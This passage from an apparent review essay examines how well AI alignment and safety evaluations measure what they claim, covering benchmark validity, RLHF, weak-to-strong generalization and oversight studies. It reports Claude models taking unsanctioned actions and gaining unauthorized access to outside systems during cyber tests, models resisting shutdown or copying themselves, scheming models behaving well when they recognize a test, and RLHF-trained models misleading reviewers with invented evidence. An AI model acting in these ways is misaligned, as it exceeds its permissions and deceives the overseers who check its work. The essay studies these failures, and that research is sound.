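The specialists alone were right on 87 claims and the challenger alone on 104, but together they were right on 115, so auditing was better than trusting either one. But when the challenger disputed a correct answer, it persuaded the specialist in 4 of 23 cases (17%). Nobody had trained this challenger to win audits. A developer whose ranking depended on audits would have a reason to train a model to win them, and people who overlook errors in a polished report may also overlook them in a polished argument. The specialist and the challenger were both wrong on 16 claims, and those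 labels stayed wrong because the procedure examines only disagreements.

Audit-then-score also contaminates the criterion by design, because an AI system helps to write the labels used to score it. A label changes only if the auditor accepts the challenger's verdict, so an audit can raise that challenger's score but not lower it. The challenger in the second and third audits was DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own fact-checker, running on two different models. With the weaker model, it later scored 83.4% on the final labels, against 69.1% for the best rival. Some of that lead may come from labels it had helped to change. It probably also has a real advantage, since no rival beat it on the hidden claims, whose answers were fixed in advance.

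As safeguards, Huang and colleagues keep every version of the labels with the reasons for each change, and plan a new expert review whenever updates have altered more than 5% of the labels. They also tried requiring a second auditor, an AI, to approve each change, but this made little difference. Accuracy rose from about 86% to 88% in the second audit and fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third. The hidden claims are the most useful safeguard because a persuasive challenger cannot change their answers. But they are a good check only if they resemble the claims in dispute, and a deliberately inserted error may be easier to settle than a real scientific disagreement.

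Even a perfect audit would establish only what the published literature supports. The DeepFact rules count a claim as supported if a source backs it and no equally credible source contradicts it. In the 1980s, an auditor checking a claim about Exner's Comprehensive System would have found favourable results in a manual and little independent research to compare them with.

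## Alignment evaluations without an observable criterion

A hospital can check a diagnosis against a biopsy. The equivalent check for alignment, meaning how closely an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, would be to watch what the system does when it has a real chance to cause serious harm. Nobody can safely give a dangerous model that chance. Courts at least have records of outcomes for the defendants whom judges released, but there are no such records for catastrophic misbehaviour by AI systems, which developers want to prevent.

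Evaluators therefore rely on substitutes. They test whether models answer honestly, look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, or experiment on "model organisms" (models deliberately trained to misbehave). Someone then has to judge what the results imply about behaviour that nobody has observed.

### Fuzzy judgments and correlated evidence

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examine a plan to hand this work to AI agents. Each generation of agents would help study the next and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

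Alignment is hard to evaluate partly because even clear test results require subjective interpretation. A developer who wants a model to write better code can test its code, adjust the training and test again. An honesty test also produces a clear pass rate, but it is a matter of opinion how well that rate predicts the behavior of a more capable model in an unfamiliar situation. If experts misjudge the relevance of one important experiment, every assessment that relies on it is unsound.

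The other problem arises when researchers combine studies that share an assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and it passes ten studies. An aligned model would always pass, and a scheming model would pass each study half the time. If the studies are independent, the probability that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rest on one assumption about how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that a scheming model would pass every study if it were false. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and a hundred more studies that rest on the same assumption would barely change it.

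Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make such links harder to find. Agents that share weights and training data may share misconceptions, and they can produce more studies than anyone can compare. They may also make mistakes that human reviewers do not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.

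This argument explains how safety assessments could fail but does not show how often they would. Its premise about shared errors is well supported, since nine AI judges from seven developers were together worth about two independent votes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so that evaluators know the answers. That would provide a real criterion, but only for questions that people have settled.

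### Feedback from real incidents

Scientists have often shared a mistaken belief and later corrected it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects errors in most fields, but argue that alignment lacks a safe way to test repeatedly, because an error might come to light only after a developer has released a dangerous model.

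One could reply that developers release models often and can learn from their misbehaviour, since most of it is survivable. Events in 2026 partly support this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

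Anthropic also found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in earlier reports on its models. The incidents therefore count somewhat in favour of its evaluations, which had detected the relevant tendencies, although detecting a tendency does not establish how often it will lead to unauthorized access.

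The search for these incidents also shows how slowly such feedback can arrive. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed an incident from January, which the company found in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter had picked out for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but a Claude model might overlook the same things as the Claude models it was checking.

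The number of transcripts also matters less than the number of real opportunities. If something never happens in *n* independent opportunities, its true rate is probably below 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If only one in a million of the 481 million transcripts gave a model a real chance to do serious harm, there were 481 opportunities, and the rate could still be as high as 0.6%. This limit also assumes that a model behaves the same way when the stakes rise, which a scheming model would not do.

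Ordinary use and accidents therefore provide good feedback on failures that are common, visible and survivable. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning. This may not last, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. The missing criterion remains a serious problem for failures that are rare, hidden or irreversible.

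### What safety benchmarks cover

Most published evidence about safety comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or scenarios with a scoring rule. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only for risks the designers already understood, such as biased answers to set questions. Another 33 were designed to find new forms of known risks, and two were designed to find wholly unforeseen behaviour. Only 72 of the 210 listed the risks they left out.

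Scoring was also crude. In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result was a pass rate, which counts a rude remark and instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those included a principled reason for the levels used.

A pass rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose a simple adjustment:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × how common such requests are

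They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, and use a large collection of real chatbot conversations to estimate how common each topic is. The last column shows the results of applying their formula to their figures.

| Topic | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused answers per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
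| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The paper reports about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but these figures do not follow from its formula. Its main point still holds after the correction, since exposure can differ several hundredfold even when all the refusal rates look high. The adjustment also needs a measure of severity, because exposure is not the same as harm. For example, one bad answer to a suicidal person could matter more than thousands of explicit stories.

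### Crossing five benchmarks

Two benchmarks can use the same word for a harm and measure different things. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this with five popular benchmarks that all take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which combines an AI judge with a rubric and a threshold. They paired every prompt set with every scorer, for 25 combinations, and tested 13 open models on each. All five scorers graded the same answers, so any differences between their scores came from the grading.

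The scorer from ForbiddenQuestions labeled 97% of the answers to its own prompts unsafe, while the other four scorers labeled between 12% and 45% of the same answers unsafe. Across the experiment, the median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 0.155 when the scorer changed and 0.099 when the prompts changed. But changing the scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

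The choice of benchmark had less effect on the ranks of the safest and least safe models. Gemma 2 was among the three safest in every comparison, while the rank of a model adapted for finance varied across nine places. A buyer could rely on these benchmarks to identify a very unsafe model, but not to choose between two ordinary ones.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then applied a test of construct validity that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959. If benchmarks measure separate harms, two benchmarks should rank models similarly for fraud, for example. Those two rankings should also be more alike than one benchmark's rankings for fraud and for other harms. The table gives the average rank correlations.

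| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud or deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment or violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
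| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four harms pass, and the paper concludes that validity holds for concrete harms and fails for normative ones, which depend more on context and values. The claim about concrete harms is too strong. The passing margins run from 0.003 to 0.029, and with 13 models, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Elsewhere the paper is more cautious and calls the analysis exploratory.

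The failures on hate, politics and privacy are much clearer. Scorers often disagreed about answers that refused a request but still explained the topic, or that described how a privacy breach works without giving usable steps. Such answers may have more than one defensible rating. The prompts could also contribute, because the researchers matched categories by name, and two benchmarks may ask quite different questions under "privacy".

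The right-hand column also shows that, within one benchmark, a model that did well on one harm usually did well on the others. The choice of models probably explains some of this, since three of the 13 were versions modified to remove the tendency to refuse requests. A model that refuses almost nothing will do badly in every category.

### A general alignment factor

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) showed the same pattern on a larger scale. It tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as flattery, deception and resistance to shutdown. Many scenarios lasted several turns and put the model under pressure. In one, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience at a startup accelerator, and the model must decide whether to stand by its criticism. A single AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each response from 1 to 5.

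Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the rest. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and a single underlying dimension accounted for 60.2% of the variation in scores, compared with 7.8% for the next. Petrova and Burden compare this dimension to *g*, the general factor that psychologists find in intelligence tests. If they are right, evaluators could estimate a model's alignment from a few well-chosen behaviours, and training one behaviour might improve others.

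They also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978 as evidence that the behaviours measure a common construct. But any 37 scores that correlate at 0.54 on average will have an alpha of about 0.98, whatever makes them correlate. If the 37 behaviours were unrelated, but the judge gave higher scores to responses with a careful, polite tone, tone might account for 54% of the variation in every score. Each pair of scores would then correlate at 0.54, alpha would be 0.98, and one dimension would account for about 55% of the variation. These figures are close to the published result, but they would reflect the judge's scoring of tone rather than any general alignment.

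The number of responses linked Rorschach scores in a similar way, and psychologists could count it and limit it. Tone is harder to count, but evaluators could check for its influence in several ways:

- Use unrelated judges for different behaviours, so that one judge's taste cannot link the scores.
- Rewrite responses in a different tone, keep the conduct the same, and see whether the scores change.
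- Record actions directly where possible, such as whether the model deleted a file it had orders to keep.
- Train a model on one behaviour and measure whether the others improve.

Petrova and Burden compared their judge with people. Five people rated each of 50 scenarios, and their average scores correlated with the judge's at 0.84. This suggests the scores do not just reflect one model's odd preferences, though people may like a polite tone too. The judge and the human raters also gave different reasons for their verdicts. The specific faults they marked in responses had an overlap of only 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match. This could be because the criteria were confusing, or because raters formed an overall impression and then looked for reasons.

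Capability is another possible explanation. Among the 19 models with a score on a general capabilities index, the alignment factor correlated with capability at 0.72, so capability accounts for 52% of the variance. Petrova and Burden point out that this leaves nearly half unexplained. The rest could reflect alignment, the judge's taste, noise, or how much each company spends on safety training. A company that trains its models carefully will probably improve many behaviours at once, even if none of them affects the others. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their data can't rule this out.

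They also overinterpret the one exception, self-preservation, which had a correlation of −0.11 with the general factor. They interpret this as a possible tension between pursuing goals and accepting shutdown, but with 24 models, −0.11 is indistinguishable from zero. The interpretation also seems to have the sign backwards. A high score on their scale means good behaviour, so a negative correlation would suggest that the better-behaved models resisted shutdown slightly more.

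The most useful check would test whether the factor predicts something outside the benchmark. Petrova and Burden propose comparing it with incident reports and user complaints, which would at least test it against everyday failures. That comparison would reveal less about scheming. A scheming model that recognized the scenarios as tests could behave well in all 904, and its uniformly high scores would make the general factor look stronger.

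### From a model's answers to an agent's actions

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that testing a model alone cannot determine how a system built on it will behave. In an example similar to theirs, one hospital installs a model that answers questions about drug interactions immediately, while another installs the same model inside software that makes it ask about allergies and current medicines first. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the surrounding software and instructions, and C is the setting, including the users and the people who oversee the system.

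The logic is sound, but it leaves open how much S and C matter in practice. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested one part of this with 180 transcripts from three leading models. An instruction to help users check the answers raised one model's score on that behavior to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. An evaluator therefore could not assume that a benefit measured on one model applied to the rest.

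They also had two outside coders examine what 16 well-known benchmarks measure. None scored whether a response helps the user verify it, for instance by flagging uncertain claims. This is not surprising, since many of the 16 were designed to measure the general quality of a chatbot's answers. But it means a high score on these benchmarks is no evidence that a doctor could catch the system's mistakes.

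The gap is widest for agents, which use tools and act over many steps. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticizes tests in which the model reads a description of a situation and says what it would do. In one example, the model reads that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it would. A real agent would get a cheerful email about tomorrow's update among messages about lunch plans and a fire safety policy. Nobody would point out that it could copy itself or ask whether it would.

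Such a questionnaire works only if answers carry over from the bare model to the agent built on it, and from the described situations to real ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mostly dispute the first assumption. An agent receives far more information than the questionnaire supplies and can choose from far more actions. It also responds to the results of earlier steps, and may plan or use stored memories. They cite a study in which models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents. In another study they cite, standard training with human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

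These findings show that agents can behave worse than the answers suggest, but a questionnaire could still rank models correctly if the gap were similar for every model. Psychologists accept an extraversion questionnaire because its scores correlate with how outgoing people are, even if everyone exaggerates a little. The equivalent study would give many models the questionnaire, build an agent from each, and correlate the answers with the agents' behavior. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open. Until someone does that study, a good questionnaire score is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

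### Base rates and deliberately misaligned models

Misalignment may be rare, so even an accurate test could raise mostly false alarms, as with tests for rare illnesses. For example, if a test flags 90% of misaligned models and clears 90% of aligned ones, most of its flags would be expected to be false when fewer than 10% of the models tested are misaligned.

| | 500 are misaligned | 10 are misaligned |
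|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models flagged | 450 | 9 |
| Aligned models flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | 8% |
| Misaligned models cleared | 50 | 1 |
| Chance that a cleared model is misaligned | 10% | 0.1% |

If 1% of models are misaligned, about eleven in twelve alarms are false, and a developer may start to dismiss them. A second alarm from a different test with the same accuracy would raise the chance that the model is misaligned from 8% to 45% if the two tests make independent mistakes. If the second test makes mistakes on the same models as the first, the chance stays at 8%.

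The chance that a cleared model is misaligned is also very low in that column, but mostly because it was only 1% before the test. A clinic can estimate how common a disease is by following up its patients. Developers have no such estimate for scheming, so they have to assume a rate, and two people who assume different rates can draw very different conclusions from the same test result.

Researchers can measure how often a test catches misalignment by running it on model organisms, which are models they trained to misbehave. Testing equal numbers of altered and normal models inflates the share of alarms that are correct, as it does in psychology, but researchers can correct for this by recalculating that share with several base rates of misalignment.

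It is much harder to know whether the 90% detection rate applies to misalignment that arises by accident. Researchers may plant behaviours that are simpler or more obvious than natural misalignment. Suppose 10% of new models are misaligned and the test clears 90% of aligned ones. If it catches 90% of misaligned models, a model that passes has a 1.2% chance of being misaligned. If it catches only 30% of naturally misaligned models, that chance is 8%, only slightly below the 10% before the test. Researchers cannot tell from experiments on model organisms which case applies unless they have some reason to think that natural misalignment looks similar to the planted kind.

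Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on this kind of evidence. It claims that experience with adversarially designed training makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "somewhat unlikely" in Anthropic's models. The hedge is appropriate because, as Anthropic acknowledges, evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognize that it is in a test) may be more common than the company believes. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, evaluations are less likely to detect its misalignment, and these are the cases that matter most.

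### Agreeing with a conclusion but doubting the method

Anthropic's report concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. This matters because if models could misbehave without leaving evidence, finding none would do little to show that the risk is low.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. It was written for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out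 misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

These positions are consistent. A doctor may agree that a patient is healthy because she is 20 and feels well, while thinking that the test in her file is useless. In the terms psychologists used about the Rorschach, METR's reviewers were questioning the incremental validity of Anthropic's alignment evidence, since they could reach much the same conclusion from the models' limited capabilities. But that reason for agreeing will weaken as models become more capable. Anthropic would then need the alignment evidence to support the conclusion by itself, and the reviewers did not think it could.

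Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though they state that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider with only the published report would probably have been more reassured.

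METR has reached similarly divided verdicts on another risk, that AI could dangerously speed up research and development. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR had much greater access to private data when it reviewed the August report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

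## Training and overseeing models with flawed human judgment

Developers use human judgments both to train and to test models, so wrong labels can change how a model behaves as well as distort its test scores. As models take on work that people cannot easily check, developers need to know which human errors a model will learn and what might prevent this.

### How label errors enter a model

Developers fine-tune a model on labeled examples by adjusting it so its predictions match the labels more closely. The model matches thousands of labels most easily by learning patterns that hold across many of them, so labeling mistakes do the most harm when they follow a pattern.

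Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 correct answers and carelessly marks 200 of them wrong. If nothing distinguishes those 200 from the rest, the best prediction for every answer is still "correct". A model can therefore be right every time after training on labels that are 80% accurate. But if the reviewer rejected the 200 because they were short, a model can match every label by learning to reject short answers, and more labels from the same reviewer would strengthen that rule.

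*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a paper from OpenAI, reports an experiment in which random label errors did less harm than systematic ones. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representations of science questions, using sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of errors. When the errors were random, the trained classifier became much more accurate than its labels. When the labels came from a cruder classifier that used only some of the same features, the trained classifier copied many of the cruder one's mistakes and was barely more accurate. The researchers then added random errors to the cruder classifier's labels. A classifier trained on these labels avoided the added errors but kept the original ones, so it was about as accurate as the cruder classifier.

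A label that records only whether the final answer is right can hide flawed reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, describes fine-tuning a model on sets of 50,000 responses, of which between 0% and 30% reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Performance on most benchmarks fell as that share rose, especially on mathematical reasoning. Responses counted as flawed only if two AI models agreed that the reasoning was flawed. The two models may have misjudged some responses, but a check of final answers would have passed every response they flagged.

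### Training on approval

Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reviewers compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Training therefore favours whatever reviewers approve of, including wrong answers whose errors they miss.

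On a hard question, a model might initially give a correct answer 1% of the time, a convincing wrong answer 9% of the time, and an obviously wrong answer 90% of the time. Reviewers approve the first two kinds. If training removes the answers they reject and keeps the ratio of the other two kinds the same, 10% of the answers will be correct and 90% will be wrong but convincing. Approval will rise from 10% to 100% and accuracy from 1% to 10%, but the reviewers, who used to catch 90 of every 99 wrong answers, will catch none.

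Training can also magnify a slight preference. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(reward of B − reward of A))

Suppose that 60% of the time, reviewers choose an answer that agrees with the user over an equally good one that doesn't. The reward model learns to score the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. In the idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward / β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The developer sets β, and a smaller value lets the model move further from its original behaviour. With β = 0.1, the odds of the agreeing answer rise about 58-fold. A model that agreed with the user half the time before training would do so 98% of the time afterward.

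According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that a model starts to drift towards endorsing users' beliefs if, among the answers it already gives, those that endorse the beliefs have a higher average reward than those that don't. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* also cites an analysis of existing preference data in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views, so real data can contain the bias needed for this drift.

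Wen, Zhong and colleagues had already measured the effect on human reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Reviewers had 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes to judge each program, and the researchers knew which answers and programs were correct.

RLHF raised reviewers' approval of the models' output by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved accuracy. The share of wrong answers that reviewers approved rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model designed for the question-answering task, and from 47% to 70% with one trained on general chatbot preferences. The share of incorrect programs they approved rose by 18 points. These comparisons include only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed does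 not explain the increases. After training, the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the reviewers' simple tests.

The programming result depends partly on a weakness the researchers built into the reward. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because reviewers mostly relied on a few simple tests. This rule correlated with reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as two reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The models were also small by current standards, and reviewers with more time would probably have caught more errors.

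Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The same method had detected deliberately planted coding flaws almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on errors that ordinary RLHF had made misleading. This supports the concern that a test may work on model organisms and still miss problems that arise by accident.

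### Weak-to-strong generalization

A capable model may already know how to do a task better than its supervisors. In that case, their labels only have to indicate which task they want, and some mistakes may do little harm. Burns and colleagues tested this idea by putting a weaker model in the place of the human supervisor:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
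2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the best performance it could have reached (the ceiling).

They summarized the outcome as the performance gap recovered, a measure that *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) and other later studies also use:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

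If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the other two. A recovered fraction of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as if every label had been correct.

With a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Rewarding the student during training for confident predictions, even when these contradicted the supervisor, raised the figure to nearly 80%. Students did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the task a reward model performs in RLHF.

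Burns and colleagues note that their test may be easier than supervising a superhuman system, partly because the large models had probably seen similar questions, with human answers, in their original training data. To check how much this mattered, they repeated the experiment with image models that had never seen any labels. The students still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap, so prior exposure to answers does not fully explain the recovery.

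The other difference is more worrying. The large models were surprisingly bad at copying a small model's mistakes, and the largest students copied the fewest. But future models will have read a huge amount of human writing, so they may be very good at predicting human mistakes. Burns and colleagues simulated an extreme case by writing the supervisor's label into every prompt, which made it trivial to copy. The fraction of the performance gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the reward for confidence.

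Expert doctrines probably fall closer to this extreme than a small model's errors do. A language model that has read Rorschach manuals can predict what a psychologist trained on them would conclude. If a developer trains the model on that psychologist's labels, it will fit them better by predicting the psychologist than by judging the patient correctly.

Longer training can also make a student worse. On the chatbot-preference task, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then declined before they had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but identifying that moment required correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyzes the same risk theoretically, proving bounds on the student's errors that depend partly on the supervisor's accuracy and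 on how well its confidence matches that accuracy.

A wider gap between supervisor and student also seems to be harder to close. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the student in an image task recovered a steadily smaller share of the gap as the gap grew. But a smaller share of a wider gap can still be a larger improvement. In the image experiments by Burns and colleagues, the student that recovered 42% of its gap gained 7.6 percentage points in accuracy, while the one that recovered 58% gained 4.1.

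The measure requires correct labels to train the ceiling model and to score all three models. If those labels came from a profession whose judgments were mistaken, a student model that recovered the whole gap would have learned the profession's mistakes.

### Labels without human supervisors

Another approach, called unsupervised elicitation, does without human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a set of examples so that the labels make sense together, then fine-tune the model on them. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

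score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To compute mutual predictability, the researchers hide each label in turn, measure the probability the model assigns to it given all the others, and add up the logarithms of these probabilities. A second term penalizes contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without this term, the method could score well by giving every example the same label. The number α sets the balance between the two terms.

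The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the program picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that improve the score, and sometimes keeps one that lowers it so that the search does not get stuck.

| Task | Accuracy with supplied labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
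| Checking mathematical solutions | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% (human labels) | 68.0% |

The blog task is the best evidence that the method can do better than human supervision. Five people averaged only 60% on it, and the correct answers didn't depend on raters' judgment because the bloggers had stated their own gender. The last row is weaker evidence because its "correct" answer was the majority choice of four people. The method predicted that majority better than training on individual people's labels did, but the majority may have been wrong.

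Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's own human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower ones on mathematics and code. But the scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they show only that an AI judge rated the two assistants about equally.

A false doctrine can be very consistent. Suppose a model trained on many manuals that treat unusual eyes as a sign of suspiciousness uses this rule to label 100 figure drawings, half of which have unusual eyes. Each label is then easy to predict from the others. If the model gives each one a probability of 99%, the log probabilities sum to 100 × ln 0.99, or about −1. The true labels are unrelated to anything in the drawings, so the model can give each one a probability of only about 50%, and the sum is 100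 × ln 0.5, or about −69. Neither set contains a contradiction. The method would strongly prefer the manuals' labels, even though they don't indicate who is suspicious.

A model also trained on the manuals' critics might adopt the critics' view instead. This depends on which view is more salient, meaning which one the model applies more readily to the examples. Wen and colleagues showed the method's limits by defining the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem pointed to that rule. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues mathematically that such methods measure coherence against the pretrained model's prior, so they succeed when that prior approximates reality well. If nobody has yet challenged a doctrine in writing, the prior will probably include it.

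In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on harder material, including a relative of coherence maximization that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. They gave models pairs of mathematical solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of them at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution instead usually lowered it by less than 5 points.

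The researchers also used political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When they asked for factual accuracy, all but one type of method gave answers that matched the political labels better than the factual ones. This is close to the doctrine problem, because the methods found a real and consistent pattern, but not the one the researchers wanted.

In another test, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematical solutions with statements of political values. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the values, but none of the methods did this well. The mathematical items accounted for less than 60% of the variation in scores, where 50% would mean equal confidence in both kinds of statement.

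Combining several predictors, or adding labeled examples from an easier task, only partly solved these problems. The tests used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first, so stronger models may do better. But a developer who used such a method without known answers could not directly tell if it had found the wrong pattern.

### People who check a model that is usually right

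Scalable oversight methods keep people as the judges and give them help. In a 2022 experiment, people who could question a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. This may be because they answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest without evaluating them, which is a simpler explanation than that they spotted the model's mistakes. If a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer, this strategy will be right on 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.75), or 82.5%, of the questions. The advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question that the person can.

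In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 2022 data and found signs of this strategy. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. The researchers then ran two studies with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that most participants would know little about the subject. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

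In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, before and after talking to an early ChatGPT model. The model's initial answer was right on three of the four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's initial answer every time. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the initial answer was wrong, and in 20 of those 72, the model gave arguments for the right answer during the conversation. But the overall figures imply that participants answered wrongly in about 100 of the 576 cases where the initial answer was right.

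Half of the participants first read arguments for both possible answers. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but the planned tests found no significant benefit. An unplanned analysis found that they did better than the others when the model was wrong, which is the situation that matters most for oversight. Because the analysis was unplanned, this result needs to be replicated.

The second study gave people more time and better resources. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group scored 73% and the other group 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the research questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

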